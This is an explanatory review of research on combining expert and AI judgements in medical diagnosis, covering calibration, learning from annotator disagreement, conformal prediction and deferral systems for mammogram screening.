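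Double counting would produce this result, though the experiment doesn't rule out other causes. The result is also a reason for caution with ambiguous cases, where a clinic most wants help and where the same thing is most likely to mislead both the model and the expert. Recalibrating the combined probabilities against the true labels reduced the ECE at the highest level to 0.045 without changing any answers. A clinic that combines judgements this way should therefore calibrate both before and after combining them.

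### What a single answer leaves out

A confusion matrix gives every "malignant" from the same dermatologist the same weight, even if she was certain about one lesion and nearly undecided about another. Nalisnick and colleagues prove that a system that receives only one answer per case generally can't recover the expert's confidence, no matter how it combines that answer with the model's probability.

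Suppose a model assigns 75% to a large group of lesions. The dermatologist can see that they are of two kinds, equally common, with a 90% chance of melanoma for one kind and 60% for the other. In the proof, an expert has a calibrated probability in mind and answers by drawing at random from it, so she answers "melanoma" for 90% of the first kind and 60% of the second. Among the lesions she calls melanoma, the true share is

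(0.9 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.6) / (0.9 + 0.6) = 78%

The best possible combination gives 78% to all of these. That is right on average, but too low for the first kind and too high for the second. If she had stated her probability, the clinic could have used 90% or 60%. (Real experts presumably give the answer they think most likely. Here that would be "melanoma" every time, which would tell the clinic nothing.)

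Nalisnick and colleagues' general result is that the best combination stays calibrated on any groups of cases that the model's probabilities distinguish, because it receives those probabilities in full, but loses calibration on groups that only the expert distinguishes. In their simulations, the expected calibration error was zero within the model's groups. Within the expert's groups, it was 0.09 when the model and expert had related information and 0.14 when their information was independent.

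The confusion-matrix method likewise ignores how sure the expert is, and it preserves the model's calibration only if the independence assumption holds. Asking the same expert repeatedly would eventually reveal her probabilities, but only if her answers varied from one time to the next. It is usually easier to ask her how sure she is.

### Using the expert's stated confidence

In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022) collected 28,997 answers from 145 people classifying the ImageNet-16H photographs. People rated their confidence in each answer as low, medium or high. The paper's model accounts for both these ratings and the overlap between human and machine judgements.

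The method assumes that the person and the network each have a hidden score for every category, which tends to be higher for the right one. The two sets of scores are correlated, so a photograph that gets a high score for "bear" from the network tends to get one from the person too. The network's scores directly determine its probabilities, while the person's scores lead, with some randomness, to a single answer and a confidence rating that depends on how high the score for that answer was. The method uses photographs with known categories to estimate how strong the correlation is and what a rating of "high" means in practice. It then infers the most likely category of a new photograph from the answers, ratings and probabilities.

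The estimated correlation was about 0.4 between a person and a network, compared with about 0.7 between two people and 0.65 to 0.75 between two networks. Steyvers and colleagues also derive what these numbers mean for accuracy. Let s be the strength of a reader, meaning how far the score for the right category tends to stand out from the noise. For a person and a network with correlation ρ, the combined strength r is given by

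r² = (s_H² + s_M² − 2ρ s_H s_M) / (1 − ρ²)

If a dermatologist's strength is 1, adding an equally good second dermatologist, at a correlation of 0.7, raises the combined strength to 1.08. Adding an equally good network instead, at a correlation of 0.4, raises it to 1.20. The network remains the better addition until its own strength falls below about 0.79, so a model that is worse than a dermatologist may still be more useful to her than a second dermatologist.

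The formula also covers pure double counting, where the network's scores are a noisy copy of the person's and add nothing. For example, if the network's strength and the correlation are both 0.4, the combined strength is exactly 1, the same as the person's alone.

Steyvers and colleagues count a person and a network as complementary only if together they do better than both a pair of people and a pair of networks, which is a stricter test than beating either one alone. Only pairs in which the person and the network had fairly similar accuracy passed. Pairs with AlexNet, the weakest network, sometimes failed.

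Confidence ratings helped most on the hardest photographs, but not by much. At the highest level of distortion, the full method was right 74.8% of the time, compared with 73.8% without the human confidence ratings and 70.1% without the network's probabilities. The comparison slightly disadvantages the people, who gave one of three ratings while the network gave 16 probabilities. Their accuracy rose with their stated confidence, but some research on diagnosis suggests that doctors become more overconfident as cases get harder. If so, doctors' ratings might help less.

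Since correlation limits the gain, Steyvers and colleagues suggest designing models to be as independent of human judgement as possible. A network's design can affect this independence. In *Uncertainty-Aware Classification*, Kampen, Reimann and colleagues (2026) studied networks with some random parameters, where the spread of the outputs shows the network's uncertainty. On two medical tasks, the choice of which parameters were random affected how closely the network's uncertainty followed human uncertainty, and they use that choice to improve the combined decision.

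Knowing the correlation also helps a clinic decide whether another opinion is worth paying for. Asking a second dermatologist adds little if they would almost certainly agree with the first. In *Bayesian Inference for Correlated Human Experts and Classifiers*, Kelly, Boyd and colleagues (2025) use the model's probabilities and the answers so far to estimate what the remaining experts would probably answer. On two medical tasks and two sets of photographs, their method needed substantially fewer expert answers than other methods while keeping accuracy high.

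### When a better-calibrated model makes a worse partner

Because of double counting, Nalisnick and colleagues predicted that improving the model's calibration could make the combination worse when the model and the expert share information, but would help when they have different information. If both see the same photograph, the expert has less to add as the model gets closer to the true probabilities, but the confusion-matrix formula keeps adjusting by the same amount.

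They tested this on ImageNet-16H by changing a network's temperature, which alters its confidence but not its answers. The best-calibrated version never produced the best combination. Kerrigan and colleagues had reported that the combination made fewer mistakes when the network was calibrated than when it was overconfident or underconfident. Both findings could hold if the best temperature is near but not equal to the calibrated one.

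A second test used HAM10000, a collection of about 10,000 images of skin lesions. The model saw only the image. Other trained models played the part of the expert, which let Nalisnick and colleagues control what each "expert" knew:

| Simulated expert's information | Did the best-calibrated model make the best partner? |
|---|---|
| the same image, with the same network | no |
| a smaller version of the image, with a weaker network | no |
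| the image plus the patient's age and sex and the lesion's location | no |
| only age, sex and location | yes |

With the same expert, the most accurate combination used the worst-calibrated version of the model. The earlier example suggests how this can happen. When the dermatologist has nothing to add, her mistaken "benign" lowers a calibrated 70% to 35% and changes the diagnosis. The same mistake lowers an inflated 95% only to 82%, which leaves the diagnosis unchanged. One error happens to offset the other, but the resulting 82% is still too unreliable to give a patient.

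Nalisnick and colleagues also corrupted the simulated experts' answers in seven ways, by adding random mistakes or a bias towards one diagnosis. They checked the prediction for four experts on two measures, and it held in 55 of the 56 checks. But the simulated experts were small networks with access to a patient file, not real dermatologists, so the test supports the theory about shared information more than it predicts how much a particular clinic would gain or lose.

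The formula fails when a dermatologist reads the same photograph as the model. It would work much better if she were asked for her opinion of the patient's history without seeing the photograph.

### Are two calibrated probabilities enough?

These methods all need past cases with known answers, or an assumption in their place. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) prove in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* that, for yes-or-no answers, no fixed rule lets a clinic safely combine calibrated probabilities from a model and a dermatologist without knowing how the two relate.

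A weak requirement for a rule that combines the two judgements is that, in every situation, it be at least as accurate as the less accurate of the expert and the model. Even so, the only rules that meet this requirement always follow the same party, except when the other is completely certain. Averaging the two judgements fails, and so does trusting whichever party is more confident.

Here is an example with 32 lesions, built in the same way as their proof:

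| Lesions | Truth | Model | Dermatologist | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | mole | 25% | 80% | 52.5% |
| 1 | melanoma | 25% | 100% | 62.5% |
| 12 | melanoma | 100% | 80% | 90% |
| 3 | mole | 80% | 25% | 52.5% |
| 1 | melanoma | 100% | 25% | 62.5% |
| 12 | melanoma | 80% | 100% | 90% |

Averaging a model's probabilities with a dermatologist's can produce more mistakes than either makes alone, even when both are perfectly calibrated. Suppose both assess the same 19 lesions, of which 13 are melanomas and six are moles, and a lesion is classified as a melanoma when its probability is above 50%. The model assigns 25% to four lesions, one of which is a melanoma, and 80% to the other fifteen, twelve of which are melanomas. The dermatologist's probabilities follow the same pattern, but with a different four lesions at 25%. Each alone makes four mistakes, missing one melanoma and classifying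 three moles as melanomas. When one assigns 25% and the other 80%, the average is 52.5%, so averaging classifies every lesion as a melanoma and gets all six moles wrong.

A clinic with records of both probabilities would notice that every lesion given 25% by one party and 80% by the other was a mole, and could then get all 32 right. Each party's 80% is calibrated over all the lesions that receive it, but not over those to which the other party gave 25%. Peng and colleagues conclude that a guarantee requires either independence or data on how the two behave together.

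The exception for certainty suggests a cautious way to work, in which one party decides and the other steps in only to correct obvious mistakes. But a calibrated 95% isn't certain enough, and a clinic would need a great many cases to confirm that an expert who says "certain" is never wrong.

The theorem is about what can be guaranteed in every situation, so it doesn't predict that averaging will usually fail. It also concerns accuracy, not the quality of the probabilities. Peng and colleagues point out that under squared error, averaging is never worse than the worse party. In the example, averaging improves the clinic's probabilities, lowering the Brier score from 0.098 for each party alone to 0.068, but it makes the diagnoses worse when the cutoff is 50%.

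### When nobody knows how good the AI is

A clinic that has just installed a new AI system may have very few outcomes to learn from, but it can still run the system on old cases and compare its predictions with the expert's. Byun and Wilder (2026) study this situation in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*. They assume that the expert knows how reliable her own predictions are and how they relate to the AI's, but not how closely the AI's predictions follow the truth. They look for a way of using the AI that does at least as well as ignoring it in every scenario she considers realistic, and better in at least one.

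The rule uses only the part of the AI's prediction that can't be predicted from the expert's own. Suppose an expert expects a screening programme to find 30 melanomas next year. In past comparisons, when she predicted 30, the AI predicted 28 on average. This time it predicts 35, which is 7 more than usual. She adds a deliberately small fraction of that 7 to her own forecast. With a weight of 0.2, her new forecast would be 31.4.

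There is a weight that guarantees a gain if the AI's predictions have at least a minimum positive relationship with the truth and their errors are not positively correlated with the expert's. If the AI tends to be too high when she is too low, an unexpected difference between them points towards the truth.

If the errors may be positively correlated, a guaranteed gain is possible only when

γ < δ × (noise share of the expert's predictions)

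Here γ is the largest covariance she thinks possible between the two sets of errors, δ is the smallest covariance between the AI's predictions and the truth, and the noise share is the fraction of the variance in her predictions that doesn't reflect the truth. With δ = 0.4 and a noise share of one half, γ has to be below 0.2. A better forecaster can tolerate less shared error. With the same δ and a noise share of one tenth, γ has to be below 0.04.

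The difficulty is that the expert doesn't know how good the AI is. Byun and Wilder show that if she did, any information in its predictions that she didn't already have would let her do better than she would alone. The condition is therefore most useful early on, and it gradually becomes unnecessary as outcomes are collected.

They compared human forecasts with those of GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini, two language models since superseded. On ForecastBench, a collection of questions about future events, the correlation between human and model errors was 0.963. On 43 social-science survey experiments, where people and models predicted the size of each effect, the correlation was 0.216. Both correlations are positive, so neither meets the simpler condition.

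The ForecastBench figure needs careful interpretation because both errors on a yes-or-no question are measured against the same outcome, so even sensible forecasts have correlated errors. For example, two people who both give 50% for every coin toss have perfectly correlated errors, though neither has made a mistake. The human forecasts also had a mean squared error of 0.514, whereas always answering 50% to yes-or-no questions would give 0.25. The survey experiments are probably the better guide to how much people and models share real errors.

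Byun and Wilder also tried prompts meant to make the models' errors less like people's, for example by asking for contrarian reasoning or telling the model to correct likely human mistakes. Of twelve combinations of prompt and task, only the contrarian prompt on the survey experiments turned a positive correlation negative, to −0.338. The model's own predictions became less accurate, with mean squared error rising from 0.0285 to 0.0351, but the combined forecast improved. Its error was 0.00490, compared with 0.00510 using the ordinary prompt and 0.00524 for the calibrated human forecasts alone.

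## Does learning from expert disagreement make a model's confidence more accurate?

Combining an expert's judgement with a model's probability requires an expert to assess every new case. An option that takes less of experts' time is to collect several experts' answers on past cases and use their disagreement to train or recalibrate the model. Ideally, the model would then give the spot on the patient's back a probability near 60% without anyone consulting ten dermatologists again. However, a model that predicts dermatologists' answers well may or may not be good at predicting melanoma.

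### Training on the spread of answers

A classifier usually learns by minimising −log p, where p is the probability it assigns to the labelled answer. If the label is the panel's vote for melanoma, this loss keeps falling as p rises towards 1, however closely the panel was divided. With a soft label of 60% melanoma and 40% mole, the loss becomes

−0.6 × log p − 0.4 × log(1 − p)

where p is the probability of melanoma. This is lowest at p = 0.6, so the classifier gains nothing by being more confident than the panel.

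Peterson, Battleday and colleagues tested soft labels in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (2019). They collected 511,400 answers from crowd workers for the 10,000 photographs in CIFAR-10's test set, about 51 per photograph, and called the resulting dataset CIFAR-10H. They then trained eight kinds of network on these soft labels and, for comparison, on the ordinary single labels.

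On other CIFAR-10 photographs, training on soft labels raised average accuracy from 83.5% to 84.5%. On a set of less familiar images, such as zebras labelled as horses, accuracy rose from 49.4% to 51.4%. The average loss on those images, measured against single labels, fell from 2.9 to 1.8, which corresponds to raising the typical probability given to the right answer from about 6% to about 17%. The networks trained on soft labels were much less confident when wrong and only slightly less confident when right.

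This experiment doesn't make clear why soft labels helped. Asking 51 people about a photograph reveals how much they disagree, but it can also reveal that the original label was a mistake. Pavlovic and colleagues separated these two effects using the digit images described earlier, which lay annotators had labelled. Just over half of the 5,530 images came from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. The rest were synthetic, made by software that blends two digits. The annotators' most common answer differed from the original label for about 3% of the handwritten digits and about 33% of the synthetic ones.

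Pavlovic and colleagues trained three small networks on the original labels, on the new majority labels and on the new soft labels. The step from original to majority labels measures the benefit of correction, and the step from majority to soft labels measures the benefit of keeping the disagreement. These are the changes in accuracy, in percentage points, for the most capable of the three networks, with the new majority label as the right answer:

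| Test images | From corrected labels | From soft labels |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten, annotators unanimous | −0.4 | +1.6 |
| Handwritten, annotators split | −0.2 | +2.9 |
| Synthetic, annotators unanimous | +14.8 | +4.0 |
| Synthetic, annotators split | +4.4 | +4.4 |

Correcting wrong labels explains most of the improvement on synthetic digits that people found clear, and none of it on the handwritten digits. In the third row, correction accounts for 14.8 of the 18.8 points gained between the first and last kinds of training, so comparing only those two would wrongly credit the whole gain to soft labels.

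Soft labels made a larger difference to confidence. Pavlovic and colleagues measured this with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the model's probabilities match the annotators' and grows as they differ more. If annotators split 60–40, a model that outputs 70–30 has a divergence of 0.02, and one that outputs 99–1 has a divergence of 1.18. On handwritten digits that the annotators disagreed about, the network's divergence was 1.66 after training on majority labels and 0.67 after training on soft labels. On the synthetic digits, the divergence fell from 0.91 to 0.48. It hardly changed on images that the annotators all labelled the same way.

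The uncertainty in soft labels also has to fall on the right images. The synthetic digits originally came with soft labels, which were probabilities that another model had produced. A network trained on those labels had a divergence of 1.61 from the annotators on images they disagreed on, worse than the 0.91 it had when trained on plain majority labels.

Only about six people labelled each image, so soft labels don't necessarily require 51 opinions. But Pavlovic and colleagues used simple images and small networks on purpose, and they warn that the results may not hold for medical images.

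### Recalibrating a finished model

A clinic that buys a model usually can't retrain it, but it can adjust the model's probabilities. Temperature scaling does this with a single number, T. Values above 1 lower the model's confidence. The clinic chooses T using a set of labelled cases, and Tao and colleagues show that labels decided by vote lead to the wrong value.

In their simplest demonstration, Tao and colleagues used artificial data in three clusters. Annotators agree about two of the clusters and split 70–30 on the third, so the voted label there is always the same. The researchers trained a network on voted labels, then used more voted labels to choose the temperature. This gave T = 0.62, which turns 90% confidence into 97%. The expected calibration error (ECE) against voted labels fell from 3.25% to 1.11%, but the ECE against a randomly chosen annotator's answer rose from 6.26% to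 9.64%. Two other standard recalibration methods had almost the same effect.

Every voted label in the ambiguous cluster is the same, so raising the network's confidence there always reduces the loss. Once that confidence nears 100%, it overstates the annotators' agreement by 30 points. If a third of the cases were in that cluster, this alone would produce an overall error of 10 points, close to the 9.64% in the experiment.

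On more realistic data, temperature scaling with voted labels helped, but not enough. Tao and colleagues tested two networks on each of four datasets. CIFAR-10H was one. Another was ChaosNLI, in which 100 people judged whether one sentence follows from another. The other two contained skin lesions. The table gives the ECE against a random annotator's answer, in percent, for one network on each dataset:

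| Method | CIFAR-10H | ChaosNLI | ISIC 2019 (skin) | DermaMNIST (skin) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No recalibration | 4.97 | 27.79 | 25.87 | 34.56 |
| Temperature from voted labels | 4.29 | 10.55 | 18.72 | 22.25 |
| Temperature from all annotations | 1.51 | 3.22 | 9.76 | 5.13 |
| Temperature from one random annotation per case | 1.45 | 2.82 | 10.09 | 5.07 |
| Temperature from smoothed voted labels | 1.57 | 4.16 | 9.34 | 5.05 |

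Voted labels reduced the error in all eight combinations of network and dataset, so the harm in the artificial example isn't typical. But they produced temperatures that were too low. On CIFAR-10H, voted labels gave T = 2.03 and the full annotations gave T = 3.18. For a yes-or-no question, the first temperature would lower a confidence of 99.9% to 97%, and the second would lower it to 90%.

The fourth row is the most useful for a clinic. One answer from a randomly chosen annotator gives very little information about a particular lesion, but the clinic is estimating only one number, the temperature, from thousands of lesions. If dermatologists split 60–40 on many similar lesions, about 60% of the single answers will be "melanoma", and the temperature adjusts to that. Taking a vote removes this information. On CIFAR-10H, collecting more annotations per photograph and then voting made ordinary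 temperature scaling worse, because one annotator's answer is still random, while a vote of 51 removes nearly all the disagreement. A clinic would therefore do better to buy one opinion per lesion than to pay for several and store only the winning answer.

The last row is for clinics that have only the winning answer from each vote. Tao and colleagues subtract the model's average confidence in these answers from 100% and spread the remainder evenly over all the possible answers to make a soft label. For example, if the average confidence is 80%, then 20% of each label is spread evenly. This uses the model's uncertainty as an estimate of how much people disagree, which can be inaccurate. With a second network on the ISIC 2019 lesions, the method lowered the ECE only from 17.04% to 15.49%, while the full annotations lowered it to 7.10%.

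A more flexible recalibration method doesn't make up for voted labels. Tao and colleagues tested one that can adjust each class separately as well as how the classes affect one another. When they fitted it to votes, it did worse than ordinary temperature scaling in seven of the eight combinations. When they fitted it to the full annotations, it cut the ECE by 55% to 87% compared with ordinary temperature scaling.

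These improvements in average confidence don't necessarily help a clinic tell an ambiguous lesion from a clear one. When there are only two possible diagnoses, changing the temperature doesn't change how the cases are ranked by confidence. Tao and colleagues also report the squared distance between the model's probabilities and the annotators' on each image, which is a better test of whether the model can separate ambiguous cases from clear ones. On CIFAR-10H, the flexible method cut the ECE from 4.29% to 1.25%, but the squared distance fell only from 0.112 to 0.109. Another method had the lowest ECE, at 0.72%, but its squared distance was 0.115, slightly worse than that of ordinary temperature scaling.

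The medical results need more caution because the dermatologists' answers were simulated. Tao and colleagues had no panel answers for the skin images, so they generated them from a table of error rates based on published figures. In ISIC 2019, an image labelled "melanoma" got nine answers, each with a 73% chance of being "melanoma" and a 14% chance of being "mole". A textbook melanoma was therefore as likely to cause disagreement as a borderline one. The experiment shows that the methods can correct a model's confidence when annotators disagree at roughly realistic rates, but not whether they can find the lesions that real dermatologists disagree about. Tao and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest chest X-ray collections with several real readers as a better test.

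### Sets of answers with guaranteed coverage

Conformal prediction has a similar problem with voted labels. Instead of one diagnosis with a probability, it gives a set of diagnoses, and it guarantees that the set contains the right one at a chosen rate. Suppose a clinic wants 90% coverage and has 99 past lesions with labels. It looks up the probability that the model gave to the labelled diagnosis of each lesion and takes the tenth lowest of these as a threshold. If that is 15%, the set for a new lesion contains every diagnosis with a probability of at least 15%. The guarantee holds for any model, however bad, as long as new lesions come from the same source as the old ones. (A bad model gives large sets.)

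The guarantee applies only to the kind of label the clinic used. If dermatologists split 60–40 towards melanoma on every lesion and the model reproduces that split perfectly, the voted label is always melanoma. The threshold is therefore 60%, and every set contains only melanoma. These sets cover 100% of the voted labels but only 60% of the dermatologists' answers.

Stutz, Roy and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth*, found a milder version of this with real dermatologists. When they calibrated sets on voted labels for 72% coverage, coverage of the dermatologists' own labels fell about 10% short on average. They closed this gap by drawing several labels for each past case at random from the experts' distribution and calibrating on all of them. In the imaginary clinic, 40% of the drawn labels would be "mole", so the threshold would fall to 40% and every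 set would contain both diagnoses.

Several labels from one photograph aren't independent cases, so the usual proof no longer applies. Drawing a single label per photograph would avoid the problem, but the threshold would depend more on which labels happened to be drawn. *E-Values Expand the Scope of Conformal Prediction* (2025) explains that the proof for several labels allows up to twice the intended rate of misses. A target of 72% coverage, or 28% misses, would guarantee only 44% coverage, though actual coverage may be much higher. The paper restores the full guarantee by replacing p-values, the usual measure of how badly a label fits, with e-values, which can be averaged without this loss. *Conformalized Credal Regions for Classification with Ambiguous Ground Truth* (Caprio et al., 2025) presents another method for ambiguous labels, which gives smaller sets than classical conformal prediction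 and separates epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty.

The experts' distribution also depends on how researchers compute it. The dermatologists in the study had ranked possible diagnoses, and Stutz and colleagues gave the first a weight of 1, the second 1/2, the third 1/3 and so on. A dermatologist who listed melanoma first and mole second therefore counted as 67% to 33%, whether they were nearly certain or nearly undecided. Stutz and colleagues say their guarantee covers the labels that experts would give. They consider a guarantee about the patient's actual condition impossible with such data, because identifying it would usually take invasive and expensive tests.

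### Using expert votes to find a model's mistakes

Khalin and colleagues use expert disagreement to decide which of a model's answers need checking. They start from the division of an ensemble's uncertainty into epistemic and aleatoric parts, and argue that the aleatoric part is hard to estimate from ordinary labels, partly because modern networks tend to be overconfident. So they estimate the two parts with two ensembles:

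1. Train the first ensemble on the ordinary labels. It gives the answers, and the spread between its members is the epistemic part.
2. Make a copy of each member and continue its training on the experts' average votes. The uncertainty within these copies is the aleatoric part.
3. Add the two parts and send the cases with the highest totals to an expert.

If pᵢ is the probability from member i of the first ensemble, p̄ the average of these, and qᵢ the probability from member i of the second ensemble, then

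uncertainty = average of (pᵢ − p̄)² + average of qᵢ(1 − qᵢ)

Suppose every member of the first ensemble gives a lesion a 95% probability of melanoma. With that ensemble alone, the total uncertainty would be 0.05, and the lesion would go to the bottom of the review queue. If the second ensemble has learned that dermatologists split 60–40 on lesions like this one, the total rises to 0.24, close to the maximum for the aleatoric part, so an expert will review the lesion even though the prediction is still melanoma.

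Khalin and colleagues tested the method on four tasks. In the first, a network decides whether a photograph of a blood sample shows clumping, which determines the blood type. The second is outlining nodules in lung scans, the third is outlining parts of the optic nerve in photographs of the retina, and the fourth is answering questions about medical research (PubMedQA). For each method, they removed the most uncertain cases step by step, up to 80%, and plotted the accuracy of what was left. For the outlines, they removed pixels instead of cases. The score is the gap between this curve and the curve for a perfect ranking, so lower is better:

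| Task | Ordinary ensemble | Two ensembles | Experts vote on every test case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood samples | 4.28 | 2.18 | 2.37 |
| Lung nodules | 2.63 | 2.44 | 1.38 |
| Retina | 12.54 | 6.45 | 6.27 |
| Medical questions | 110.32 | 100.85 | 66.11 |

The second ensemble cut the gap by about half on two tasks and by less than a tenth on the others. (On the retina, the ordinary ensemble did better with the spread between its members alone, which scored 9.72. Compared with that, the improvement is about a third.)

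For the blood samples, Khalin and colleagues also measured how well each method separated right answers from wrong ones. The AUROC was 0.889 for a single network and 0.942 for the two ensembles. An ordinary ensemble reached 0.900, so some of the gain came from using an ensemble and the rest came from the expert votes.

On the medical questions, the AUROC rose only from 0.709 to 0.732, compared with 0.818 when using the experts' actual votes. There were only 450 questions to learn from, with two experts per question. Real votes may also reflect knowledge that a network can't learn from the question, in which case the clinic still has to ask the experts. Khalin and colleagues tried using repeated answers from a language model in place of the votes. The gap fell only from about 0.110 to 0.109 on the same scale (the table multiplies these figures by 1,000), and the ranking was no better than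 the ordinary ensemble's when only a few cases were removed.

Six specialists had rated every blood sample, so Khalin and colleagues could compare panels of different sizes. When they used the votes directly, the best panel was the three most accurate specialists. All six together were almost twice as good as an average specialist, but only slightly better than the best one. This is a good argument for choosing annotators carefully, but Khalin and colleagues identified the best specialists from their accuracy on the whole dataset, which a laboratory couldn't know in advance. Also, when they trained the second ensemble on the votes, larger panels mostly gave better results. Three good experts may therefore be enough to consult about a case, while a network that learns from their votes benefits from more.

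All of these results concern ranking. Khalin and colleagues decided against measuring calibration error because it is hard to apply to outlines and to interpret. Their results therefore support using expert votes to choose cases for review, but don't show whether the model's stated probabilities became more accurate.

### Opinion and outcome

The main objection to all these methods is that a model can learn the experts' mistakes along with their uncertainty. When half the lesions in a group are melanomas, the cautious dermatologists described earlier answer "melanoma" 60% of the time. Recalibrating a model to their answers would raise its predicted probability of melanoma from 50%, which was correct, to 60%. This would reduce its ECE against the dermatologists' answers from ten points to zero but increase its ECE against outcomes from zero to ten points.

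The problem remains even if the votes are used only for ranking. These dermatologists split 90–10 on a typical melanoma and 70–30 on a typical mole, so the aleatoric uncertainty is 0.09 for the melanoma and 0.21 for the mole. The review queue would fill with moles, even if the model had missed as many melanomas.

One argument for these methods is that experts often hesitate for good reasons. A faint or blurred feature can mislead a network as well as a person, and combining the experts' labels by vote hides their hesitation. If experts' errors aren't strongly biased in one direction, their disagreement should be a better guide to the model's errors than labels that seem certain. Researchers can test this wherever they know the right answer from a source other than the annotators.

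Handwritten digits offer a small test of this kind, because each MNIST label records the digit that the writer meant to write. Pavlovic and colleagues scored their networks against these labels as well as against the annotators. On the digits that annotators disagreed on, the most capable network had a Brier score of 0.454 after training on majority labels, 0.425 after training on the writers' own labels, and 0.370 after training on soft labels. It makes sense that soft labels did better than even the writers' own, because a label of "7" contains no information about how much the digit looks like a 1. The other two networks also did best with soft labels. But the test included only about 180 of these disputed digits, and nearly everyone can read digits, so the annotators had little reason to share a bias.

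The blood samples are a better test because they involve specialists and a medical fact. Zaychenkova, Iarchuk and colleagues (2024), in *Expert-aware uncertainty estimation for quality control of neural-based blood typing*, introduced the dataset that Khalin and colleagues later used. It has 3,139 images, and the right answer for each comes from the donor's medical record. Six specialists rated each image on a five-step scale from "definitely negative" to "definitely positive". Zaychenkova and colleagues then asked how many of the most uncertain images a laboratory would have to set aside for the network to be 99% accurate on the rest:

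| Source of the uncertainty score | Share of images set aside |
|---|---|
| Disagreement within an ordinary ensemble | 48.3% |
| The specialists' ratings alone | 36.3% |
| Ensemble disagreement plus ratings predicted by networks | 20.4% |
| Ensemble disagreement plus the specialists' actual ratings | 9.4% |

For a laboratory with 1,000 images, learning from the specialists would cut the number to check by hand from 483 to 204. The specialists' ratings were much more useful combined with the ensemble than alone, which suggests that the specialists and the networks were unsure about different images. Since the right answers came from medical records, the improvement can't be explained by a model learning to agree with the people who graded it.

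Blood typing is a favourable case, though, because the specialists were correct about 96% of the time on average, which left little shared error for a network to learn. The same may not hold for dermatologists who split 6–4 on a lesion. The results also concern ranking again, so the evidence that expert disagreement can improve probabilities when they are tested against facts rather than opinions comes from the 180 digits.

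The other studies can't fill that gap. Peterson and colleagues scored their networks against CIFAR-10's labels, which people had chosen by looking at similar small photographs. Tao and colleagues and Stutz and colleagues used expert opinion, real or simulated, as the target. Khalin and colleagues studied outlines of lung nodules and optic nerves, for which the reference is a specialist's drawing.

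A clinic can reduce its dependence on the experts' habits by training the model on the dermatologists' votes, so that it learns which lesions are hard, and then recalibrating it on biopsy results. Recalibration corrects a general excess of caution without changing how the model ranks the cases, but it can't correct a bias that affects only some kinds of lesion unless the clinic recalibrates those separately. The number of biopsies needed may be manageable. On CIFAR-10H, Tao and colleagues needed only about 250 images to bring the ECE below 2%, but they had about 51 answers for each image. A biopsy gives only one, so a clinic would probably need more than 250 lesions.

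## Does sharing cases between experts and AI improve diagnosis?

Breast-cancer screening provides the best evidence on this question. In Europe, two radiologists normally read each mammogram (an X-ray of the breast), so screening records contain separate expert opinions, and later biopsies reveal some of their errors. If a mammogram looks suspicious, the programme recalls the woman for further tests. Researchers first tested sharing cases between radiologists and AI by simulating it on old records, and later tried it in working clinics.

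### Replaying old mammograms

*Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* (Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues, 2022) develops and tests an approach called decision referral, using 1.2 million mammograms from the German screening programme. A model scores each mammogram from 0 to 1 for suspicion of cancer. The system reports mammograms scoring below a lower threshold as normal and flags those scoring above an upper threshold as suspicious. A radiologist decides the cases in between.

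For their main results, they set the lower threshold so that 97% of the cancers in a validation set scored above it, and the upper threshold so that 98% of the healthy women scored below it. These are the results at two screening sites that had contributed no images to the model's training, with two other pairs of thresholds for comparison:

| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Mammograms correctly cleared by the model |
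|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 87.2% | 93.4% | none |
| Model alone | 84.6% | 91.3% | 91.3% |
| Decision referral, main setting | 89.8% | 94.3% | 63.0% |
| Decision referral, least work for radiologists | 86.8% | 95.9% | 73.8% |
| Decision referral, highest sensitivity | 93.3% | 91.0% | 44.5% |

The model was less accurate than the radiologist overall, but dividing cases between them gave higher sensitivity and specificity than the radiologist alone. The model handled the cases with its highest and lowest scores, where it was more accurate than the radiologist, and the radiologist read the rest. Deferral works only when, as here, the model and the expert are stronger on different cases.

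However, the data contained no cancers that both of the original radiologists had missed, so the simulation couldn't test whether the system would find or dismiss such cancers. A sensitivity of 87.2% therefore means that one radiologist found 87.2% of the cancers that two radiologists found between them. The simulation also assumed that radiologists would accept every automatic decision. Vara, the company where most of the researchers worked, funded the study.

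### Learning where the clinician does better

Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral*, present a system called CoDoC that learns from past cases when to defer. It needs only the scores from a finished diagnostic model, so a hospital can use it with a commercial product that it isn't allowed to alter. It works as follows:

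1. Collect past cases for which the hospital has the model's score, the clinician's opinion and the result of a biopsy or laboratory test.
2. Divide the cases into four groups according to whether the patient had the disease and whether the clinician thought so. In each group, estimate how common each score is, using a smooth curve.
3. For each score, use the four curves to work out how deferring would change sensitivity and specificity. Defer wherever the gain outweighs the loss, given how much the hospital values each.

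Suppose the model would recall every woman whose score falls in a narrow band. The band contains 3% of all healthy women and 1% of all women with cancer, and a radiologist would clear them all. Deferring these cases to the radiologist raises specificity by three percentage points and lowers sensitivity by one. This is worthwhile if the hospital values a point of sensitivity less than three times as much as a point of specificity.

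This is the deferral rule's comparison between model and expert, using only each case's score. The smoothing matters because a hospital may have very few past cancers. Many pairs of thresholds can then fit the old cases equally well, but some will do badly on new ones. CoDoC did better than a direct search for the best thresholds when there were few past cases, and almost the same when there were plenty.

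Dvijotham and colleagues tested CoDoC on the mammograms of 25,856 women in the UK, with the cases it deferred going to the usual double reading. Compared with double reading for everyone, they report 25% fewer false positives at the same false-negative rate, and 66% less work for clinicians, as the number of readings per woman fell from 2.1 to 0.7. (The published specificities, 96.1% for double reading and 96.9% for CoDoC, imply a reduction in false positives closer to 20%.)

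Double reading had a sensitivity of only 67.6% in this test. The UK data included cancers confirmed by biopsy up to 39 months after the mammogram, some of which may not have been visible at the time. This makes the test harder and more realistic than the German one, so the low sensitivity doesn't mean that British radiologists are worse than German ones.

Another version of CoDoC deferred about 15% of the cases, each to a single radiologist. Its specificity was 96.5%, higher than that of double reading, but its sensitivity was 64.4%, about three points lower. Dvijotham and colleagues still describe it as more accurate than double reading.

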